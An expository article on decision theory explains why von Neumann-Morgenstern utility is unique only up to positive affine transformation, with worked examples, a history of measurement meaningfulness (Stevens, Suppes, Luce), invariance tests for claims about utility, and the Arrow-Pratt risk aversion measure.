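# Which claims about utility are meaningful when utility is fixed only up to a positive affine transformation

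## Why is utility fixed only up to a positive affine transformation?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944) showed that any agent whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms has a utility function. If a function u fits the agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function fits. Replacing u by au + b is called a positive affine transformation.

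People often read more into utility numbers than this allows. They call one outcome twice as good as another, say that an outcome has negative utility, or add up the utilities of a whole population. Whether such claims make sense depends on which features of the numbers come from the agent and which were chosen by whoever assigned them. The proof of the theorem shows exactly which are which.

### Preferences over gambles

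A gamble (many authors prefer "lottery") is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The outcomes need not be money. Bonanno (2015), whose open-access game theory textbook sets out the theory with full proofs, mentions the state of a person's health and whether it rains on the day of her outdoor party. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

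EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₘu(oₘ)

Gambles are needed because a ranking of outcomes alone cannot support meaningful averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. Suppose an agent has only ranked some outcomes, and each is assigned a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But the 5 could be replaced with a 10 without changing the ranking, and the second coin flip would then have the higher average, 5. The ranking therefore doesn't determine which coin flip she prefers.

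So the theory starts from preferences over the gambles themselves. In Bonanno's version, an agent obeys the axioms when all of the following hold:

- Of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
- If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- Between two gambles whose only prizes are the best and the worst outcome, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the best (monotonicity).
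- Every outcome is exactly as good to her as some gamble between the best and the worst (continuity).
- If she swaps one prize in a gamble for something she likes exactly as well, the new gamble is exactly as good to her as the old one (independence).

She also has to treat a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equal to the single gamble with the same overall chances.

Not everyone accepts these axioms as demands of rationality. Continuity, for instance, implies that she would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars. Many people deny that any risk is small enough, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has a worse problem, which is easier to see once we have assigned numerical utilities.

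### Building the numbers

We assign the number 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome B in between, we offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. She chooses B if p is close to 0 and the gamble if p is close to 1. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of p in between, and by monotonicity there is only one such value. We define the utility of B as that value.

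In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff's utility is set at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0, Bangkok's is 0.75. If she were instead indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 5% chance of Cardiff and a 95% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility would be 0.05, and she would consider it hardly better than Amsterdam.

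We still need to show that these numbers predict her choices among *all* gambles, including those with many prizes. In any gamble, we can replace each prize with the best-or-worst gamble that she likes exactly as well. By independence, she is indifferent to each swap. Only two prizes then remain, and the overall chance of the best one is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₘu(oₘ), which is the expected utility of the original gamble. For example, a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff is as good to her as a 7/8 chance of Cardiff, because half of 0.75 plus half of 1 is 0.875. By monotonicity, she prefers whichever gamble reduces to the higher chance of the best outcome, which is the one with the higher expected utility.

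Bonanno counts at most m − 1 questions in the whole procedure for m outcomes, none of which uses the word "utility". The first question is for the ranking, and then there is one for each outcome between the best and the worst.

Some people's preferences don't fit any utility function. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais surveyed people well trained in probability about prizes of 5 million dollars, 1 million dollars and nothing. Most preferred a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Most also preferred 1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Let 5 million have utility 1, nothing have utility 0, and 1 million have utility u. The first preference requires 0.1 > 0.11u, so u is below 10/11. The second requires u > 0.1 + 0.89u, so u is above 10/11. No number satisfies both conditions, so a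 person with both preferences has no utility function. Bonanno draws the usual conclusion that expected utility theory concerns how rational people should choose and describes actual people less well. Everything below is about agents who obey the axioms.

### Why two utility functions can differ only in zero and unit

Nothing forced the choice of 0 and 1. Let u be any utility function for the agent, on whatever scale. Since she is indifferent between B and the gamble, the two have equal expected utility:

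u(B) = p·u(best) + (1 − p)·u(worst)

Subtract u(worst) from both sides and divide by the gap between best and worst:

p = (u(B) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

The left side is a fact about the agent, which she could report without knowing about utility. The right side is B's position on the scale, as a fraction of the way from worst to best. So every utility function for this agent must put B at the same fraction. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4.

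The uniqueness theorem has two halves. The easy half is that every positive affine transformation works. Suppose u represents the agent's preferences and let v = au + b with a greater than zero. The expected value of v for any gamble is

p₁(au(o₁) + b) + … + pₘ(au(oₘ) + b) = a·EU + b,

because the probabilities sum to 1 and b therefore comes out whole. Going from u to v multiplies the expected utility of every gamble by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Neither step can change which of two gambles has the higher figure. (A negative a would reverse all her preferences, and a = 0 would turn her into someone who does not care what happens.)

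For the other half, suppose u and v both represent the same preferences. Take any outcome x and let p be the probability at which she is indifferent between x and the best-or-worst gamble. The formula for p holds for both functions, so

(v(x) − v(worst)) / (v(best) − v(worst)) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Solving for v(x) gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where

a = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) and b = v(worst) − a·u(worst).

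Both gaps are positive, so a is positive. Neither a nor b depends on x, so the same two numbers convert u into v for every outcome, which proves the theorem.

Bonanno reaches the same conclusion by contradiction. He rescales both functions to run from 0 to 1 and supposes that they still differ on some outcome, with values of, say, 0.7 and 0.6. Under the first function, the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Under the second, she prefers the gamble, so the two functions cannot both represent her preferences.

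The proof divides by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, so it requires an agent who is not indifferent among all options. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expected Utility* states the theorem with this condition. If an agent is indifferent among all options, every outcome has the same utility, so the difference is zero and can't serve as a unit.

Suppose an agent has utilities 0, 6 and 10 for three outcomes. We can apply the transformation 2u − 30 to these utilities and, for contrast, we can square the original utilities.

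| Scale | Worst | Middle | Best | Coin flip between worst and best | Position of middle outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 60% |
| 2u − 30 | −30 | −18 | −10 | −20 | 60% |
| u² | 0 | 36 | 100 | 50 | 36% |

Every number in the second row is negative, but the middle outcome is still 60% of the way from the worst to the best, since (−18 + 30) / (−10 + 30) = 12/20. The agent also still prefers the middle outcome to the coin flip, because −18 is more than −20, just as 6 is more than 5. Squaring the original numbers keeps the three outcomes in order but puts the coin flip ahead of the middle outcome. The squared numbers describe a different agent, one who would trade the middle outcome for any gamble between the best and worst outcomes with more than a 36% chance of the best.

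A coin flip was enough to distinguish the squared numbers from the originals, but detecting smaller changes requires gambles with more carefully chosen probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function*, an online explainer, describes an agent who assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. She prefers vanilla for certain to a 50% chance of chocolate, and a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla. The explainer notes that she would rank these three options in the same way if chocolate were worth 8.1 to her. But 0, 5, 8.1 is not a positive affine transformation of 0, 5, 8, and the two disagree about a 62% chance of chocolate, which is worth slightly less than vanilla if chocolate is worth 8 (0.62 × 8 = 4.96) and slightly more if it is worth 8.1 (0.62 × 8.1 = 5.02). The theorem takes as given her preferences over *all* gambles, whereas an observer who has seen only a few choices is left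 with a range of possible utility functions that differ in more than their zero and unit.

### Rank, Celsius and length

Everyday temperature scales have the same structure. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which is a positive affine transformation. The designers of the Celsius scale could have chosen reference points other than the freezing and boiling of water, or assigned different numbers to those points, and the scale would still have described the same temperatures.

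In their review *Measurement*, Narens and Luce (1986) credit the psychologist S. S. Stevens with classifying scales by their admissible transformations, the changes of number that still represent the same underlying facts. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, any change that keeps the order is admissible. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, only positive affine transformations are admissible, so the zero and the unit are both arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as length, only multiplication by a positive number is admissible, so switching from metres to feet changes the unit but not the zero. The utility of an agent who obeys the axioms is measured on an interval scale. Stevens also argued that scientific claims should hold under every admissible transformation, an idea that the next section develops into a formal test.

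Length has a fixed zero because rods can be laid end to end, and the length of the joined rod must equal the sum of the two lengths. If we added a constant b to every length, the joined rod would gain b but the sum of its parts would gain 2b, so b must be zero. Utility has no fixed zero because gambles have no comparable operation. Two outcomes can instead be mixed in some proportion, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, and the utility of the mixture is the weighted average of their utilities. Adding b to the utility of every outcome adds b to every such average, so the rule still holds. Narens and Luce give a physical case of the same kind, the temperature that results from mixing two gases in fixed proportions.

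Two free choices therefore remain, a zero and a unit. One way to make both at once is to pick any two outcomes that the agent is not indifferent between and give them any two numbers in the right order, after which her preferences settle all the rest. (Weaker axioms leave more freedom than this, and extra assumptions can take some of it away.)

### What the numbers stand for

"Utility" in this sense represents preference, not an amount of pleasure. It is built from the agent's preferences among gambles, without any information about how outcomes feel. If she would rather hear a painful truth than a comfortable lie, the truth gets the higher number. Utility is also not a further good that she seeks. As Arbital puts the point, the agent with the ice cream wants chocolate, and not as a means of getting utility. The number records how strongly she prefers chocolate compared with the other options.

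She doesn't need to know the numbers either. Bonanno observes that a person can be fully aware of her own preferences and still be unable to answer the question "what is your utility function?", which nobody could have asked her before von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem. She can say what chance of Cardiff she would accept in place of Bangkok, and her utility function summarizes answers like that one.

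## When is a statement about utility meaningful?

A statement about an agent's utility is meaningful if it is true for every utility function that represents her preferences, or false for every one. These functions are all positive affine transformations of one another, so a statement S about a utility function u is meaningful if, for every a > 0 and every b, S is true of u exactly when it is true of au + b.

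Suppose the agent's utilities for her three outcomes are 0, 6 and 10. "The middle outcome has 60% of the utility of the best" is true on this scale but false on the scale 2u − 30, where the two utilities are −18 and −10 and the first is 180% of the second. The statement is meaningless because its truth depends on the scale. "The middle outcome is 60% of the way from the worst to the best" is meaningful because this fraction is the same on every scale.

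### Where the criterion came from

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensations. Its 19 members debated for years without agreeing. One wrote that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is "not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until someone gives a meaning to adding sensations. The physicist Norman Campbell, who also sat on the committee, held a similar view. Robinson (1963) recounts in *A Set-Theoretical Approach to Empirical Meaningfulness of Measurement Statements* that Campbell thought real measurement needs a physical operation that behaves like addition, such as putting two weights in the same pan of a balance. Utility would fail that requirement because there is no such operation for combining outcomes.

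Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement, and asked how far we can change the numerals and still use them for the same purpose. He used the answer to classify scales as ordinal, interval or ratio, mainly to decide which statistics suit which data. For example, any change that preserves order leaves the same item at the median, but not necessarily at the mean. He also called it meaningless to say that one value on an interval scale is twice another, but never defined "meaningless". *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* (Fisher, 2004) quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts, who finds the definition implicit in Stevens and traces its explicit form to the philosopher Patrick Suppes.

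Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, began with two claims about the sun's mass. A physicist would need to know the unit to judge whether the mass is greater than a million, but not to agree that it is at least ten times the earth's. Suppes proposed that a statement with numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of those quantities. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, made this a definition by changing "only if" to "if and only if".

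They also corrected the common misreading of Stevens that each type of scale has a list of permitted operations. It is meaningless to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. The claim is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2, but becomes false if we lower every reading by 1. Yet it is meaningful to say that the mean maximum in January was higher than in February, although computing a mean involves adding. If every reading rises by b, so does each mean, and b cancels from the comparison, as it does when we compare the expected utilities of two gambles. We therefore have to test whole statements, whether or not the things measured can be physically added.

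### False, meaningless, or in need of a scale

A false statement can be meaningful. Open Measure's *Meaningful Statement using Scales*, an entry in an online dictionary, gives the example of a person who claims to be twice as tall as a 20-metre obelisk in Istanbul. The claim is false in metres, feet and every other unit. Similarly, the claim that our agent's middle outcome is closer to her worst than to her best is false on every scale, so it is meaningful.

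Suppes and Zinnes discuss the claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. If the readings were 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the claim is true in Fahrenheit. In Celsius the readings are 43.3 and 37.8, the ratio is 1.15, and the claim is false. A claim whose truth depends on the scale in this way is called "meaningless" in a technical sense, even though people can understand it and do arithmetic with it. Robinson thought the expression "empirically meaningful" unfortunate because readers so easily associate it with broader philosophical debates about meaning.

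"It is 20 degrees" has no truth value until we know the scale. Adding "Celsius" gives it one by supplying two reference points: the sentence now means that the temperature is a fifth of the way from the freezing point of water to its boiling point. That remains true in Fahrenheit, where 68 is a fifth of the way from 32 to 212. Suppes and Zinnes similarly take "this sample weighs 1.679 grams" to mean that the sample has 1.679 times the mass of the chemist's gram weight. Likewise, "Bangkok has utility 0.75" is incomplete until we add that Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1.

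A scale is still arbitrary after we name it. If we specify Fahrenheit, the statement that the ratio is 1.10 becomes true, but Suppes and Zinnes call it a very special kind of truth, one about the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of scale. They point out that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish Fahrenheit from Celsius, and everyone recognizes that looking for one would be absurd. Similarly, someone who says that an agent's first option has twice the utility of her second on his scale may be right, but the ratio mostly reflects where he put the zero.

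The test is ambiguous when a statement's truth depends on the scale for some agents but not for others. For example, "Coffee has at least three more units of utility than tea" is false on every scale for an agent who prefers tea, but its truth depends on the unit for an agent who prefers coffee. On one reading of the test, the statement is meaningful for the agent who prefers tea. Suppes's formal definition requires a sentence to be invariant whatever the data turn out to be, so under that definition the statement is meaningless for both agents. This stricter reading is more useful because we usually want to know whether a statement makes sense before we know whether it is true.

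### Why a fact about preferences has to be invariant

Suppose that u and v represent the same agent's preferences, and that some claim is true of u but false of v. The agent would choose the same gambles whichever function we used to represent her preferences. So her preferences don't settle the claim, and anyone who asserts it is relying on something else.

Logicians use the same reasoning to prove that one concept cannot be defined in terms of others. They give two interpretations of the theory that differ only in the concept at issue. Suppes (2006), in *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*, attributes this method to Padoa, who published it at the start of the twentieth century. Here we hold the preferences fixed and vary the utility function. Since an outcome can have utility zero under u and not under v, "has utility zero" cannot be defined in terms of preferences.

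If a statement's truth value differs between u and v, the agent's preferences don't settle it, but an invariant statement isn't necessarily informative about them. "The utility of Bangkok is 4 or it is not 4" is true on every scale, although each half is meaningless. Suppes noticed the same oddity in statements about mass in 1959. One of his remedies was to require every simple part of a sentence to be invariant, and to classify each sentence as true, false or meaningless. A compound sentence with a meaningless part was then meaningless too.

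That remedy interferes with ordinary logic. "Every number greater than 2 is greater than 1" is true and meaningful. It implies "if this object's mass is greater than 2, it is greater than 1", which has two meaningless parts. Suppes therefore had to restrict the rules of inference so that every line of a proof was meaningful. In later work with Zinnes, he went back to testing whole statements and conceded in a footnote that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Sentences about utility like the one about Bangkok do no harm, because they are true of every agent and so give no information about any of them.

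### Automorphisms and endomorphisms

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the test from sentences about numbers to relations among the things measured. A structure is a set of things together with some relations among them, such as a set of outcomes and the relation "at least as good as". An endomorphism assigns each thing a counterpart in the same structure and preserves the relations. In that example, x is at least as good as y exactly when x's counterpart is at least as good as y's. Two things may share a counterpart, and some things may not be the counterpart of anything. If neither happens, the endomorphism is an automorphism.

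On Luce's account, a relation is meaningful if every automorphism preserves it. Roberts and C. H. Franke objected that endomorphisms matter too, and Roberts defended this view in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*.

Luce's and Roberts's tests can give different results even with only three outcomes. Suppose an agent likes cake best and is indifferent between tea and coffee. The only automorphisms are the identity and the one that swaps tea and coffee, and both preserve the relation "is a different outcome from". The endomorphism that sends coffee to tea and leaves tea and cake alone does not preserve it, because it sends two different outcomes to the same one. The relation therefore passes Luce's test and fails Roberts's. Failure seems to be the right result for a claim about utility, since tea and coffee have the same utility on every scale.

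The tests also give different results for "twice as good". Imagine raffle tickets for a single prize, one for every chance of winning from 0 to 100%. The structure consists of the agent's preferences among the tickets and the operation of mixing them, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two tickets to play. An automorphism must leave the certain win and the certain loss in place, because they are the best and worst tickets. Every other ticket is a mixture of those two, so it also stays in place. The only automorphism is the one that moves nothing, so every relation among tickets passes Luce's test, including "has twice the chance of winning".

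Now we attach a coin toss to each ticket. Heads wins the prize outright, and tails means that she plays the ticket as usual. An 80% ticket becomes a 90% ticket, and a 40% ticket becomes a 70% ticket. This preserves all her preferences and all mixtures, so it is an endomorphism, but the better ticket no longer has twice the chance of the other. The effect is the same as moving the zero of a utility scale. If a loss has utility 0 and a win 1, the original tickets have utilities 0.8 and 0.4. Adding 1 to both gives 1.8 and 1.4, which are in the same ratio as 90 and 70.

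Roberts's test gives the better answer about "twice as good", but it is too strict elsewhere. "Has a better than even chance of winning" fails the test because the added coin toss turns a 40% ticket into a 70% one. Yet we can define this property using only the agent's preferences, since a ticket has it if she prefers that ticket to a coin toss between the best ticket and the worst. The property passes Roberts's test only if we restate it as a relation among three tickets, naming the best and the worst. Luce's test is too lenient. If somebody painted each ticket red or blue at random, "is red" would pass, although no description in terms of preferences and mixtures would single out the red tickets.

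### Is invariance enough?

Narens and Luce wrote in their 1986 review that the problem of meaningfulness had not been satisfactorily resolved. The red tickets illustrate one reason, which Narens has continued to emphasize. Suppes, in his 2006 review of Narens's book on the subject, agrees that if a structure's only automorphism is the identity, everything in it counts as meaningful. Some axiom systems for comparing the probabilities of events have this feature, and nobody thinks that every formula about them is therefore meaningful.

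In *Theories of Meaningfulness*, Narens calls an assertion meaningful for a branch of science if it belongs to the subject matter of that branch. Where invariance doesn't help, he uses definability, counting a concept as meaningful if we can define it from concepts that are already meaningful. To make this exact, he adds "meaningful" to set theory as a new basic term and compares five closely related systems of axioms for it. Suppes accepts that invariance needs a supplement, but he doubts that the new term adds anything substantial. He thinks logicians' existing theory of definition, including Padoa's method, is more relevant than set theory.

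Other researchers have used invariance as a premise. Falmagne and Narens (1983) introduced a notion of meaningfulness that is close to the one in measurement theory but differs in what they call a critical respect. Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, define meaningfulness formally and show that, together with fairly weak further conditions, it yields exact laws such as the Pythagorean theorem and Beer's law, which describes how a solution absorbs light. These derivations show how much invariance can rule out, but not why it should be what makes a statement meaningful. Rizza (2025) argues that philosophers do not yet adequately understand measurement theory as a whole.

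In a passage that Fisher quotes, Roberts reports wide agreement that a statement must be invariant to be meaningful. Whether every invariant statement is meaningful remains open. We can reject "twice the utility" without settling that question, because the claim is not invariant.

### Which facts do the numbers represent?

Suppose someone holds that utility measures pleasure, and that pleasure has a natural zero at which an experience is neither pleasant nor painful. He will accept au as an admissible transformation but reject au + b, so "twice as pleasant" is meaningful for him. He can apply the same criterion of meaningfulness as everyone else, but he requires utility to represent more facts. Someone who considers only the agent's ranking of outcomes, and not gambles, requires it to represent fewer. She must accept every order-preserving transformation, which makes even comparisons of utility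 differences meaningless.

The history of temperature has a parallel. The Stefan–Boltzmann law states that the energy a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Heating a surface from 27 to 327 degrees Celsius doubles its temperature as measured from absolute zero, so it radiates 16 times as much. Applying the law to the Celsius figures, whose ratio is about 12, would give a factor of more than 20,000. Textbooks often state that the law holds only for temperatures measured from absolute zero. Robinson goes further and argues that the law isn't even meaningful on a scale without an absolute zero. Thermometers alone gave physicists no reason to prefer one zero over another, but radiation does. Anyone who believes that utility has a real zero needs to point to a fact that gives a similar reason to prefer it.

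The invariance argument therefore depends on the premise that there is nothing to utility beyond preferences over gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes that those preferences cannot settle whether one outcome is twice as good as another, but without the premise, something else might. No purely mathematical argument can establish the premise, because someone has to choose which facts to represent. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the structure that researchers extract from an experiment as a "drastic reduction" of everything that happened in it. Nebel, and separately Morreau and Weymark, have also questioned whether rules for combining different people's utilities must be invariant.

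We also have some choice in how numbers represent the facts. Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, observes that we could measure length so that the number for two joined rods is the product of their numbers instead of the sum. Addition is simpler and more familiar, but no formal reason favours it. We can do the same with utility. We can replace 0, 6 and 10 with 2⁰, 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, which are 1, 64 and 1,024, provided that we also value gambles by a weighted geometric mean instead of a weighted average. A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is then worth the square root of 1 × 1,024, or 32. That is less than 64, so the agent still prefers the middle outcome. On this scale the admissible transformations are raising every number to the same positive power and multiplying by a positive constant, and a comparison of differences becomes a comparison of ratios. Because the same preferences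 can be described in either way, we can test whether a statement is meaningful only after we have settled how its numbers represent the agent's preferences.

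## Which statements about one agent survive a change of scale?

When we value gambles by weighted averages, we can test any statement about utility by replacing u with au + b and checking whether its truth value can change. A puzzle about ice cream illustrates a quicker method that works for many statements. In *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, Liron (2016) imagines having utility 3 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. He prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, because 0.5 × 8 is 4, which is more than 3. Adding 4 to both utilities makes them 7 and 12. Half of 12 is 6, which is less than 7, so he now seems to prefer the vanilla, although adding a constant should not change any preference.

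The calculation leaves out what happens if he doesn't get the chocolate. Having no ice cream has utility 0 on the first scale, so omitting it made no difference. On the second scale it has utility 4, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which is still more than 7. The original comparison gave chocolate a weight of 0.5 and vanilla −1, for a total of −0.5. The missing outcome has a weight of 0.5, so including it brings the total to zero.

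### The zero-sum test

Many claims about utility say that some weighted sum is at least zero:

w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ) ≥ 0

The weights here are fixed numbers and may be negative. A claim of this form is invariant exactly when its weights sum to zero. To prove this, let S be the weighted sum and W the total of the weights.

1. Replacing u by au + b turns S into aS + bW.
2. If W = 0, the result is aS, which has the same sign as S because a is positive.
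3. If W is not 0, then bW can be any number we like, so one choice of b makes the result positive and another makes it negative.

The same proof works for "greater than zero" and "equal to zero". Step 3 does not depend on the agent's preferences, so for every agent, a claim whose weights don't add up to zero is true on some scales and false on others.

To apply the test, we move all the utilities to the left-hand side and add up their weights. "A is at least as good as B" becomes u(A) − u(B) ≥ 0, whose weights, 1 and −1, sum to 0, so it passes. "A has at least twice the utility of B" becomes u(A) − 2u(B) ≥ 0, which fails because its weights, 1 and −2, sum to −1.

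The test works because every claim that passes it is equivalent to a preference between two gambles. If we move the negative terms back to the right, the weights on each side have the same total, and dividing by that total turns them into probabilities. For example, "the gain from C to B is at least twice the gain from B to A" becomes 3u(B) ≥ 2u(A) + u(C). After dividing by 3, this means that she likes B at least as much as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C. If the weights don't balance, no such pair of gambles exists, because the probabilities in any gamble add up to 1. In Liron's puzzle, the probabilities in one of the two "gambles" added up to only one half.

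### Claims that pass

When we compare the expected utilities of two gambles, the weight on each outcome is its probability in the first gamble minus its probability in the second. The weights therefore add up to 1 − 1 = 0.

We can also compare differences. "The gain from B to A is at least as large as the gain from D to C" gives A and D weights of 1 and B and C weights of −1. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, lists this as the typical meaningful comparison on an interval scale, just as comparing ratios is typical of a ratio scale. The ratio of two differences has the same value on every scale, because b drops out of each difference and a cancels:

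[(au(A) + b) − (au(B) + b)] / [(au(C) + b) − (au(D) + b)] = [u(A) − u(B)] / [u(C) − u(D)]

Whether such a ratio also measures how strongly the agent feels is a separate question.

Standard scores survive too. An outcome's standard score is the number of standard deviations by which its utility is above the mean of some list of outcomes. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, a change of scale turns them into am + b and as, so

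(au(A) + b − (am + b)) / as = (u(A) − m) / s.

For an agent with utilities 0, 6 and 10, the standard scores are −1.30, 0.16 and 1.14 on every scale. These scores depend on the list of outcomes, so adding a fourth outcome could change them. The standard deviation is 4.1, but it becomes 8.2 if we double the utilities, so only comparisons between standard deviations are meaningful. Stevens allowed the standard deviation on interval scales but reserved the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, for ratio scales. This agent's coefficient is 0.77, and it falls to 0.27 if we add 10 to every utility.

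If the outcomes are amounts of money, we can ask about the shape of the utility function. It is concave if, for any two amounts x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

u(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t·u(x) + (1 − t)·u(y).

Concavity survives a change of scale. A utility function u is concave if u(tx + (1 − t)y) − tu(x) − (1 − t)u(y) ≥ 0 for all payouts x and y and every t between 0 and 1. The weights on the three utilities are 1, −t and −(1 − t), which sum to zero, so adding a constant to u leaves the left side unchanged, and multiplying u by a positive number preserves its sign. An agent with concave utility likes getting a gamble's average payout for certain at least as much as the gamble itself. Economists call such an agent risk averse.

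Some claims about the shape of a utility function contain an unspecified constant. "Her utility is proportional to her money" says that u(x) = αx for some positive number α. Suppes and Zinnes let such constants change with the scale and ask whether any value still makes the claim true. Suppose that 1 dollar has utility 2 and 2 dollars have utility 4, so α is 2. Adding 1 to both utilities makes them 3 and 5, which are not proportional to 1 and 2, so no value of α works. The weaker claim that her utility is a straight line, u(x) = αx + β, survives because replacing u with au + b only changes α to aα and β to aβ + b. The claim that u(x) = α log x + β survives for the same reason. It even survives a switch from dollars to cents, which adds a constant to log x and so changes only β.

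An agent's utility is bounded on every scale if it is bounded on one, although the size of the bound depends on the scale. Bounded means that some number M exists such that every utility lies between −M and M. This is always true if she has a best and a worst outcome, but not necessarily if she would always prefer another year of life. Suppose n more years have utility n/(n + 1), so the utilities are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, always below 1. On the scale 100u − 50, they are −50, 0, 16.7, 25 and so on, always below 50. In general, if every value of u lies between −M and M, every value of au + b lies between −(aM + |b|) and aM + |b|.

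The bound on her utility affects her choices. She would not give up one certain year of life for a 50% chance of a longer life, however long, and a 50% chance of no more years. An agent for whom n years have utility n would give up the certain year for a 50% chance of three years and a 50% chance of none.

### How risk averse is she?

An agent with a concave utility function u is risk averse, but the size of the second derivative u″ does not measure how risk averse she is. The second derivative of au + b is au″, where a is positive, so a change of scale preserves the sign of u″ but can change its size. For example, doubling all her utilities doubles u″ without making her any more cautious.

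As Baillon and L'Haridon (2020) recount, the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt proposed dividing by the slope. EconPort's *Measuring Risk-Aversion*, from an online economics handbook, explains that they needed a measure that would stay the same under an affine transformation. The Arrow-Pratt measure is −u″/u′, where the minus sign makes it positive for a risk-averse agent. When we change the scale, b disappears as soon as we differentiate, and a cancels:

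−(au + b)″ / (au + b)′ = −au″ / au′ = −u″ / u′

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related this measure to the risk premium, which is the amount of money an agent would give up to avoid a gamble. Suppose she has wealth x and faces a gamble z whose average payout is zero and whose variance is σ². Her premium π satisfies u(x − π) = E[u(x + z)], where E stands for the expected value. If the gamble is small, the left side is approximately u(x) − πu′(x) and the right side is approximately u(x) + ½σ²u″(x). Setting them equal gives

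π ≈ ½σ² × (−u″(x) / u′(x)).

The premium is an amount of money, which we could discover by offering her choices. It can't depend on our utility scale, so the measure on the right can't either.

For example, suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth and she has $100,000. Her Arrow-Pratt measure is 1/100,000 per dollar. A coin flip to win or lose $1,000 has a variance of 1,000,000, so she would pay about $5 to avoid it. If we multiply her utilities by 1,000 and subtract 7, the second derivative of her utility becomes 1,000 times as large, but she would still pay about $5.

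We can also recover the utility function u from the measure, r, using the formula in *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), a summary of Pratt's article. Since −r is the derivative of log u′, we integrate −r, take the exponential and integrate again. Each integration introduces an arbitrary constant. The first becomes a multiplier of u and the second is added to it, so they are the a and b of a positive affine transformation. The measure therefore contains exactly what her preferences determine about u.

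For instance, if r is a positive constant c, the formula gives u(x) = −e^(−cx), up to a and b. Making this agent k dollars richer multiplies all her utilities by the positive number e^(−ck). That is an admissible transformation, so she accepts and rejects the same gambles as before.

The measure also lets us compare two people. *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (Crawford, 1991) gives a theorem that covers gambles of any size. One person's measure is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth if and only if, for every gamble, the sure amount she likes just as well as the gamble is no greater than his. The comparison needs no common unit of utility, because each person's unit cancels within their own measure.

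Comparing coefficients of absolute risk aversion requires a common unit of money. Raskin and Cochran, in *Interpretation and Transformation of Scale for the Pratt-Arrow Absolute Risk Aversion Coefficient*, warn that the coefficient stays the same when we rescale utility but changes when we rescale money. They argue that researchers who overlooked this left it unclear which values count as "slightly" or "very" risk averse. The agent with $100,000 has a coefficient of 0.00001 per dollar, or 0.01 per thousand dollars. Multiplying it by her wealth gives her relative risk aversion, which is 1 in either unit. Relative risk aversion depends on where we start counting her money, and it is 0.1 if we count only what she has above $90,000.

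### Claims that fail

Some claims don't survive a change of scale even though their weights sum to zero. "A has 10 more units of utility than C" gives A and C weights of 1 and −1, but it compares the weighted sum with 10 instead of 0. Doubling every utility makes the difference 20, so the claim becomes false. Arbital likewise says there is no invariant way to state how much utility an agent scored over its life, since we could just as easily say it scored twice as much.

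Percentage comparisons depend on where the scale puts its zero, even though they don't mention units, as we saw with the temperatures of two days. "A's utility is 25% higher than B's" has weights 1 and −1.25, which don't sum to zero, so it doesn't survive a change of scale.

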